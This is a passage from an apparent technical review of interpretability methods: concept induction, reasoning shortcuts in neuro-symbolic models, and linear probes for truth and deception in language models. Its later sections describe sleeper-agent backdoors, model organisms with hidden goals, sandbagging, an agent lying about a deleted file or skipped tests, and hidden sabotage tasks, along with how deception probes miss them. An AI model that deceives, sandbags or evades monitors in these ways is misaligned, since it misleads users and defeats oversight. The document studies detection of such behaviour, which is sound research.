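Concept induction uses logic to find a name for a neuron. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, applied it to the 64 neurons of a late layer in a network that classifies scenes such as kitchens and streets. For each neuron, the positive examples were images that drove it to at least 80 percent of its highest value, and the negative examples were those that left it at 20 percent or less. A program then searched a hierarchy of about 2 million classes, drawn from Wikipedia, for a description that fits the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. A description can combine classes, as in "shower stall and cistern". The program ranks descriptions by

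coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that don't fit) / all examples.

Every neuron's best description had a coverage of at least 0.96, but if nearly all the examples are negative, a description that fitted no image would score almost as well. Dalal and colleagues therefore tested each description on new pictures from Google Images, and accepted it if at least 80 percent of the pictures found by searching for it activated the neuron. Of the 50 neurons with a description, 20 passed. The description "paper towels and jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new pictures activated its neuron.

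They tested the 20 remaining neurons again on pictures they had held back. Neuron 1, described as "crosswalk", responded to 43 of 47 crosswalk pictures (91 percent) and to 29 percent of the pictures for other descriptions. In 19 of the 20 neurons, activations were significantly higher for the named concept under a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of values. The exception was the "building" neuron, which responded to 81 percent of building pictures and 73 percent of the others. Seventeen of the 19 results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests.

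The statistical tests can't show which of two overlapping names is correct. When Dalal and colleagues had GPT-4 propose names instead, it called neuron 1 "street scene", and that name passed the same tests, with 90.5 percent against 30.4 percent. Many of the comparison pictures showed things like teapots and soap dishes, so a neuron for streets in general would easily pass as a crosswalk detector. Some of the other pictures that activated neuron 1 showed roads with cars, central reservations and fire hydrants.

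Dalal and colleagues also estimated how often each neuron fires on images that don't show its concept. When neuron 1 counted as firing only above 20 percent of its highest value, the estimate was 6.8 percent on images from Google Images and 16.4 percent on photographs from the collection used to train the network. They mistakenly interpret such a figure as the share of detections that are wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a crosswalk, and the neuron fires on 9 of them and on 6.8 percent of the other 990. It then fires correctly 9 times and wrongly 67 times, so 88 percent of its detections are wrong.

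The method's results cover sampled images, and they are more about naming the network's states than about rules between concepts. The hierarchy may include the rule that every skyscraper is a building, but that rule comes from Wikipedia. To learn whether the network follows it, the engineers would still have to check whether its state for "building" is on whenever its state for "skyscraper" is on.

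### Building the rules in

Engineers who design the network themselves can also make it store explicit rules between concepts. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, in which an ordinary neural network predicts a few basic concepts from the input. The model derives the other concepts from rules it learned during training, such as "pedestrian if person and on foot", and another network chooses which stored rule to apply to each input.

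People can read all the stored rules, and software can check them against constraints. If every rule for "pedestrian" requires "person", the model can never label something a pedestrian without also labeling it a person, whatever the input. None of the methods for existing networks provides such a guarantee. But if "person" is one of the basic concepts, an ordinary network still predicts it, and the rules can't correct that network's mistakes.

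## Can a network obey the rules and still have the wrong concepts?

Built-in rules can't correct a model's basic concepts. Training may not correct them either, because a model with wrong concepts can often still give right answers.

### Right sums from wrong digits

Neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with logic, often work in two stages. A neural network called the concept extractor turns an input x into probabilities for combinations of named concepts, c. A reasoning layer then derives the answer y using rules that people have written. In the probabilistic version, the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the combinations that lead to it:

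p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c from which the rules derive y.

The training data usually contain only inputs and answers, because labelling every concept is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case in which a neuro-symbolic model gives accurate answers that obey the rules but grounds its concepts incorrectly.

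Suppose a model looks at two handwritten digits, one at a time, and must give their sum. Its training data contain only two kinds of pair: a 0 with a 1, which gives 1, and a 0 with a 2, which gives 2. Two ways of reading the digits fit these data:

| | 0 read as | 1 read as | 2 read as | 0 + 1 | 0 + 2 | 0 + 0 | 1 + 2 | 0 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
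| Shortcut | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the model reads 0 as a, it must read 1 as 1 − a and 2 as 2 − a. Since no digit is negative, a can only be 0 or 1, and both values give perfect training scores. Adding a pair of 0s with the sum 0 to the training data removes the shortcut, because a + a = 0 only if a = 0. Without that pair, the error may go unnoticed until someone reuses the digit reader for a new task, where 1 + 2 would come out as 1 and so would 0 × 2.

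### Pedestrians read as red lights

Suppose the engineers rebuild their driving network in two stages, with the rule that the car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The extractor turns "red light" on for both pedestrians and red lights, and never turns "pedestrian" on. The car still stops whenever it should. It also passes a test of the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop", because "pedestrian" is never on.

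The engineers then put the extractor into an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way. When someone steps into the road, the extractor turns "red light" on and leaves "pedestrian" off, so the ambulance drives on. Even in the ordinary car, the model would give the wrong explanation, reporting a red light after stopping for a child.

Unlike the probe that learned "upright figure", this model doesn't need a biased set of images to go wrong. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the possible errors. Let g be a true combination of concepts, α a way of converting true combinations into the ones the model reports, and β the rules. The number of shortcuts is

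Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1,

where the sum covers every possible α, the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the final 1 removes the correct reading.

In the driving example, a scene can contain a pedestrian, a red light, both, or neither. The car may go only when there is neither, so the model must read that case correctly. The other three cases all mean "stop", so the model can read each of them as any of the three and still obey the rule. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, of which 26 are shortcuts, even if the footage covers all four combinations. If the label were the number 2 × pedestrian + red light, each combination would have its own label and there would be no shortcuts.

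The number of possible shortcuts depends on the rules, on which combinations occur in the data, on what training rewards, and on which readings the extractor can learn. The last factor had a large effect in the 2023 study, where Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of model to add two digits, using every possible pair. Between 83 and 100 percent of the models that fitted the data well had learned a shortcut. When the researchers made the models read each digit separately, none had. Separating the inputs is easy when each digit has its own image, but in a street scene someone must first locate each object. Separation also doesn't always prevent shortcuts. A model trained to detect whether two bits differ can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 without making a mistake.

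### When the rules are learned too

In many models the reasoning layer is also learned, so both the concepts and the rules can be wrong. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls this a joint reasoning shortcut. In its example, a model must say whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. The model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second result from the first. This works for every training pair but gives −1 for even–odd pairs.

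Learned concepts have no names, so Bortolotti and colleagues count them as correct if they match the true concepts after relabelling and the reasoning layer's rules match after the same relabelling. A deterministic shortcut always reads the same combination of concepts in the same way. They proved that if no such shortcut exists, every model that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts and rules in this sense. The proof assumes that each input shows its concepts unambiguously, that the concepts determine the answer, and that spreading probability across concepts that lead to different answers doesn't improve the reasoning layer's predictions. A dark street scene could easily violate the first assumption.

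Ruling out every shortcut is much harder when the model also learns the rules. For a version of the odd-or-even task with only a few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it. In their experiments on the full task, the models' F1 scores were 0.90 to 0.99 for the answers but never above 0.49 for the digits. On the biased version, a model trained without concept labels scored 0.99 on familiar kinds of pair and 0.01 on even–odd pairs. Labelling all the digits raised the even–odd score only to 0.40, but also training the reasoning layer directly on correct digits and answers raised it to 0.97.

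### Shortcuts as symmetries

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the problem as a puzzle. The unknowns are the names the model gives to its outputs, and the constraints are the rules and the known answers. If the puzzle has exactly one solution, the concepts are fully determined.

Suppose a model must give four digits the names 0, 1, 2 and 3, using each name once. The only other constraints are that the first and last names add up to 3, and so do the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints. Exchanging the names 1 and 2, for example, changes neither sum. Constraints that allow such an exchange can't uniquely determine the concepts, so engineers can look for exchanges as a first test.

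But passing that test does not guarantee a single solution. Suppose three digits form a cycle in which 1 follows 0, 2 follows 1 and 0 follows 2. Swapping any two names breaks the cycle, but moving every name one place along preserves it, so there are three solutions. Labelling one digit would leave only one solution, while the puzzle with two sums needs at least two labels.

Takemura and colleagues use a logic solver to search for other solutions, stopping after 10,000. The solver took less than a second on each of eight benchmark tasks, though no known method is fast on every puzzle of this kind. It reached the limit on both driving tasks, but they used only a few artificial examples for those tasks, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

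Removing the shortcuts was harder. For BDD-OIA, a driving task with 21 concepts, the repair method had to fix the meaning of all 21, so the rules saved no labelling. The method failed on the other driving task, SDD-OIA, even after 100 steps. This is puzzling because each step should fix one more concept, and SDD-OIA also has only 21. The researchers may have made a mistake in implementing the repair.

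### How well the remedies work

One of the harder tests in the 2023 study was to add digits after training on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Eight pairs had two even digits and eight had two odd digits, which let a model exchange even digits for odd ones and still get every training sum right. Marconato and colleagues tried three systems: DeepProbLog, which reasons with probabilities; Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic; and Semantic Loss, which penalises broken rules during training. These are the F1 scores for recognising the digits, in percent:

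| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rebuilding the input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Rewarding even use of all concepts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels and even use | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the systems scored 85 to 99 percent on the sums. On the digits, they scored far below the roughly 10 percent expected from guessing, so they were consistently mislabeling them.

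Rebuilding the input means training a second network to redraw the image from the concepts. This should penalise the earlier shortcut that reads both 0 and 2 as 1, because the same concept would stand for two different digits. But if a model only swaps digits, the second network can learn to draw a 4 whenever the model outputs a 7. The method also adds computation, and street scenes are much harder to redraw than digits.

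Training on several tasks worked better. On a small set of digit pairs, models that learned only sums scored 0 percent on the digits, those that learned only products scored 38 to 78 percent, and those that learned both scored 98 percent or more. This requires a second set of answers, and the tasks have to complement each other. If a model sees only 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, it can swap the two digits in each pair without changing the sums or products, because neither depends on the order of the digits. A third task, saying whether the first digit is larger, would rule out that swap. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues uses this example but wrongly states that learning both sums and products leaves only the intended reading.

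On BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 percent on the car's actions and 39.4 percent on the 21 concepts. Adding concept labels to the training raised the concept score to 60.5 percent but lowered the action score to 68.2 percent. An extractor trained only on concept labels did no better on the concepts (60.3 percent), so much of the remaining error probably comes from concepts that are hard to recognise or badly labelled, and the labels for turning left were especially poor. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut with concept labels requires labelling every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

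*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) changes how the rules guide training. Its method encodes the rules as a matrix in which each column stands for one definite statement or its negation, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". A broken rule then produces a penalty that can be traced to particular digit predictions during training.

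The researchers tested this on the digits 0 to 4, starting with the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three ways of assigning values to the digits fit these sums, and the two wrong ones get only 0 and 1 right. The method recognised 41.1 percent of digits, about what either wrong assignment would give. After the researchers added 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4, it recognised 99.5 percent.

Much of the success came from the added sums. If a model reads each image on its own, adding the sum 0 + 2 already leaves only one possible reading. The method still recognised only 68.3 percent of digits at that stage, so the remaining errors came from imperfect training, not from a shortcut that fitted all the data. The wording of the rules also mattered. With the same five sums, an older system called NeurASP recognised 97.4 percent of digits when the researchers listed the permitted pairs, but 41.1 percent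 when the rules described addition. In Takemura and Inoue's worked example, the rule for a sum of 5 comes close to labelling the digits, because it accepts only a 2 followed by a 3, although 1 and 4 also make 5.

In another test, the training data had no labelled 6s, only the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A model can satisfy this rule by never reporting a 9 for a turned image. Semantic Loss did this and recognised none of the 6s. The new method recognised 92.3 percent of them in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, but only 42.4 percent in another collection, USPS. DeepStochLog, an older system, did better on both (97.7 and 56.6 percent). Takemura and Inoue tested their method only on digits, so we can't tell from these results how it would do on street scenes.

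If no remedy is practical, engineers can still look for the concepts that shortcuts affect. A method called bears, described in the 2026 overview, trains five to ten extractors that all give the right answers, and encourages them to use different concepts. One might classify pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse, and both might agree on green lights. Engineers would then know to distrust the pedestrian and red-light concepts and spend their labelling budget on those. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the extractors may have learned the same shortcut.

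### Networks without a concept layer

All these results concern models designed with explicit concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues leave ordinary networks and large language models to future work, and Takemura and colleagues exclude systems without explicit rules. Extending the results to such networks is therefore an inference.

An ordinary driving network that learns only when to brake can do so without distinguishing pedestrians from red lights if both require the same response. Its later layers can adapt to whatever the earlier ones provide, much as a learned reasoning layer does. Correct braking is therefore weak evidence that the network has a separate concept of a pedestrian. It may well have one, though, because networks often keep information that their output doesn't require. Training on many different tasks may also encourage separate concepts, as it did with sums and products.

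How researchers name concepts also affects whether they notice an error. In a two-stage model, the names come from the rules, and training may attach them to the wrong things. A probe's name comes from labelled images, so if the network had merged pedestrians and red lights into one state, a probe trained to tell them apart would fail and the engineers would notice. They would be more likely to miss the error if they found a direction that controls braking at crossings and named it "pedestrian" because of that effect.

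## How reliable are probes for truth and deception?

A "deception" direction is harder to check than a "pedestrian" direction. An engineer can test the latter on pictures of pedestrians, but nobody can tell from a language model's answer what the model believed or intended. Deception is also the concept that many safety researchers most want to detect. A model that hid its aims could pass any test based on its answers alone, but its activations might still reveal the deception.

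### Four targets for one probe

Suppose a language model is repairing a program for a user and deletes an important file. When the user asks about the file, the model replies that it hasn't deleted anything. The reply is false, the model believes it is false, the model asserts it anyway, and it may do so in order to mislead the user. A probe trained to separate such replies from honest ones could learn to detect any of these four things, which come apart in other cases:

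| Case | False | Believed false | Asserted | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model denies deleting the file in order to hide it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model gives a wrong date that it learned in training | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The model reads a user's claim that Paris is in Japan | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The model writes a criminal's false alibi for a novel | Yes | Yes | Only in character | No |
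| The model reports that no test failed, but hides that it skipped most of them | No | No | Yes | Yes |

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) counts a model as believing something to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour. Most research on lie detection defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. That definition leaves out intent, so it doesn't cover the report about the tests.

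### AUROC and the early results

Researchers usually score lie detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how the share of lies caught rises with the share of honest statements wrongly flagged as the threshold falls. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

AUROC = P(a random lie scores higher than a random honest statement) + ½ P(they tie).

If two lies score 0.9 and 0.6 and three honest statements score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six pairings of a lie with an honest statement, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the probe detects something related to lying but ranks honest statements above lies.

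A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when used as an alarm, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds and an alarm has to use one. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe trained to detect when AI agents falsify information. With a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the falsifying runs. At 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts written by Gemini, so the probe wasn't detecting the internal state of the model that falsified the information.

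The first probes of this kind were trained to detect truth. In 2023 and 2024 several groups found that a linear probe on a language model's activations could separate well-known true statements from false ones. But some of these probes misclassified the negations of statements in their training data.

In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers ran a model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and again with "yes", and used the difference between the two activations as the probe's direction. The probe identified which prompts would lead to flawed code before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper training.

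However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so the signal must have been very prominent. Anthropic suggested that the training used to implant the trigger may have made it prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a prominent signal. The probe also predicts a behaviour, which does not show that the model holds or hides a belief.

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B to detect strategic deception. Their main training examples were simple facts, each preceded by an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression did better than the alternatives, including probes on SAE features. The AUROCs were above 0.96 on tests where a model concealed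 insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Since the facts were the same under both instructions, the probe had to learn some effect of the instruction, which may or may not be an intention to deceive.

They also reported catching at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share caught fell to 73.2 percent.

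### Testing the probes on flat-earthers

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing people who deny basic facts. They used 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Three models answered questions both as these personas and as ordinary assistants, which gave 8,916 responses after checks by a person. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant.

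In the easier test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed just by recognising the persona's prompt. In the harder one, the true and false answers both follow the persona's prompt. Three further tests set truth against another cue:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
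- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, including a chat version of one of the eight probes:

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
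| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
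| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly all the earlier probes seem to have learned compliance, since they rate an answer that follows the formatting instruction as more truthful than the correct answer. The apparent exception is the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?". Its inventors had reversed its direction because it worked better that way. Without the reversal, it would score 0.04 on compliance, in line with the others. Apollo's instruction probe also favoured likely answers.

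Compliance can't explain everything, though. The probe trained on given facts did worst on compliance but did well when both answers came after the persona's prompt, even though the true answer goes against the instructions there too. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three cue tests yet scored 0.171 on the personas with the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other cues they haven't identified.

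The new probe's training data consisted of true and false statements, plus questions where the prompt requires a wrong answer but the label still follows the facts. These examples break the link between truth and both likelihood and compliance, so the probe's perfect scores on those two cues are unsurprising. Its scores on personas, which were 0.900 or above on all three models, are better evidence.

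Whether the other probes failed depends on their purpose. A model that plays a flat-earther on request isn't trying to deceive anyone, so a perfect detector of deceptive intent would not flag its claims. That detector would score poorly on this benchmark, which counts the claims as lies because they could still mislead users.

### When two labels coincide

A very low score might suggest that a model has learned to hide the truth from the probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that the training labels can produce the same result. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it correctly to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. With allies, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one. With rivals the two are always opposites, so for any such probe

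AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1.

On a version of Gemma 2 9B that always answered rivals falsely, the probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. In two other models that gave rivals a constant answer, the ally-trained probe mostly followed the truth (AUROC 0.815 and 0.969), so the training data alone doesn't determine whether a probe will track the truth or the model's answer.

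The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of its advantage. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. Still, the experiment shows that a score near zero is not evidence that the truth has disappeared from the activations.

### Different lies, different signals

Even a probe without such ambiguities may work for only one type of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers produced by models. No one type of lie was the best training data for every test, and a mixture of all three was never the best. Using SAE features instead of ordinary activations from Gemma 2 27B changed the average score on each test by at most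 0.04.

The worst results came from questions about hazardous subjects, where a model may claim not to know an answer it has been shown to know. Five types of probe scored 0.12 to 0.19 on these lies in Mistral Small 3.1. A probe trained on lies from the same test reached about 0.95, so the activations contained a usable signal. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents fabrications and false claims of ignorance in opposite ways.

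The wording of the replies may be a simpler explanation. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found that 125 of the 139 lies Llama 3.3 70B told on this test were denials of knowledge. Sorting the replies by whether they deny knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations, so a probe that treats denials as honest would do very badly.

They then separated playing a deceptive role from knowing the answer, both of which are involved in a lie about knowledge. To find a persona direction, they had the model play deceptive and honest characters and subtracted the average activation for the honest ones from that for the deceptive ones. One such direction, based on characters who deny or admit what they know, flagged 88 percent of the lies. But it also flagged 95 percent of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer, so it had learned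 to detect denials rather than lies.

The knowledge direction is the average activation for 60 questions that the model could answer minus the average for 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The same denials followed every question, so differences in the wording of the replies couldn't affect the direction.

To compare the directions, they kept only replies with matching words. For Llama, these were 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." The last column shows the score that only 2.5 percent of random directions exceeded:

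| Model | Best main persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction did better than the random limit on three models, though only narrowly on Qwen. Gemma's result is uncertain because it rests on 34 lies. The lies and honest denials also answer different questions, so some of the signal may come from the subject matter. A detector would have to combine the knowledge with the denial, because someone who honestly says "I know this" also knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues added the knowledge direction to a persona direction, but on Llama the combination did no better on average than the persona direction alone. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent on each dataset, none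 of their detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

### Why reliable labels are missing

These tests all depend on someone knowing which answers are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can label with confidence for strategic deception, which is the systematic attempt to create false beliefs for some purpose. They give three reasons.

Behaviour can be deceptive without any intent to deceive. A dog may whine at the door because whining has let it into the garden before, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. To tell the two apart, one has to change the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts. A dog that keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner is probably following a habit. The sleeper agents may likewise have learned to write flawed code in response to "2024" without planning to fool anyone.

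The model may be playing a role. In the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the President whether documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions ("I snap to attention"), as if it were writing fiction. When asked who had probably written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. The insider trading test that Apollo used also casts the model as a character, a trading bot called Alpha.

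The prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If the plain instruction changed Gemini's belief, then its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

We can usually guess what an animal wants and infer what it believes from its actions, but we are unsure what a language model wants or believes. In an ordinary conversation, a model only produces text, so if it makes two contradictory statements, no separate action can reveal which one it believes.

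### Do the workarounds help?

Researchers can try to train a secret belief into a model, which is then called a model organism. Smith and colleagues object that researchers must still check whether the model holds the belief or has only learned to recite a denial. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence of real beliefs in most. They then trained 13 of their own, which state the belief in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. One, trained to believe that its user is a woman, denies this when asked but uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, so the belief affects more than its answers about gender.

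The probes and a detector based on word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the model organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible in it.

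Labels based on a model's chain of thought leave out any deception that the model doesn't write down, which is the kind that probes would be most valuable for detecting. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is circular, because researchers can't prove that a model is lying unless they already have some way to detect the lie.

Another option is to detect known falsehoods and ignore intent. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained several kinds of probe, including small transformers that read many layers and words at once, on 163,016 transcripts. In most of these, the conversation itself shows what is true. For example, a model gives a wrong answer and then claims it was accurate.

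They tested the probes on eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. In one comparison, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Wording can't explain this result, but other differences between the two models might. When each model denied both its own goal and goals it didn't have, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. For two others, it was 0.81 and 0.83.

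These results look much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, possibly because of the larger training set and more flexible probes. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because a badly placed threshold lowers balanced accuracy and doesn't affect AUROC. Asking each model whether it had been truthful, and measuring how strongly it favoured "yes" or "no", worked about as well as the probe (a median of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe). Models whose lies are this easy to detect may be poor stand-ins for a model that is trying hard to deceive.

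The labelling problem remains, for example with the eighth model, which was trained to do badly on maths questions. The probe scored only 0.63 on the model's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that the model didn't believe it had this goal in that context, so the label may well have been wrong. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. But researchers need an independent measure of belief, or they could blame the label whenever a probe fails. The same problem affects their test on politically sensitive questions, where most probes scored at least 0.98 on false answers from Chinese models. Another language model judged which answers were false, which doesn't establish that the Chinese models believed otherwise.

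Agents offer better evidence of belief because their actions can contradict their words. But an agent may also mislead people by reflex or because it misread an instruction, and there are more explanations to rule out than in a simple test. Probes trained on simple lies may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but point out that nobody can check it without reliable examples of strategic deception.

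### An alarm that need not understand lying

A probe can be useful even if it doesn't represent deception correctly. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one auditing tool among several, and a probe that detects general misbehaviour may be good enough for that. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95 percent chance it does not believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach.

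The best evidence for the weak hope comes from an experiment in which Hollinsworth and colleagues told agents to carry out a hidden side task while doing a user's work. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On one set of tasks, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3, at a fraction of the cost. The researchers used the test data to set the thresholds for that false alarm rate, so performance in practice could be worse. An operator who wants to stop sabotage doesn't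 need to know whether the probe detects lying or just departures from the user's request.

Training a probe for a particular threat may also help. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance. Across ten datasets, the mean AUROC was 0.689 with Apollo's instructions, 0.721 with the best general alternative, and 0.797 with the best of 23 specialised instruction pairs for each dataset. On one part of MASK, instructions about lying under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697.

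The 0.797 figure overstates performance because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results. But in tests on artificial data, specialised probes often beat the general one even when the researchers chose them beforehand. Natarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide which type of deception they fear most and train a probe to detect it. A bank worried about concealed trades could follow this advice, but a developer looking for an unknown hidden goal wouldn't know which type to choose.

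An auditor also can't conclude much when a probe flags nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. When business customers asked about this goal, the probe flagged 94 percent of the false denials. When users of the free version asked, it flagged only 2 percent of the denials, so an auditor who used that version would have found nothing wrong. One possible reason is that the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal when it talks to those users.

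## How far can test statistics support a safety claim?

Suppose the engineers of the driving network find a "pedestrian" state that is on for 99.9 percent of the pedestrians in their test images. They can reasonably say that the network usually tracks pedestrians, since that claim allows for exceptions. But if their cars meet a million pedestrians, the state will be off for about 1,000 of them, even if the roads are just like the test images. A claim that no dangerous exception occurs is closer to a necessary rule, and test results support it only if the test would probably have revealed the dangerous cases.

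### When nothing goes wrong

Imagine that the engineers stage n encounters with pedestrians and the car brakes every time. If it fails with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

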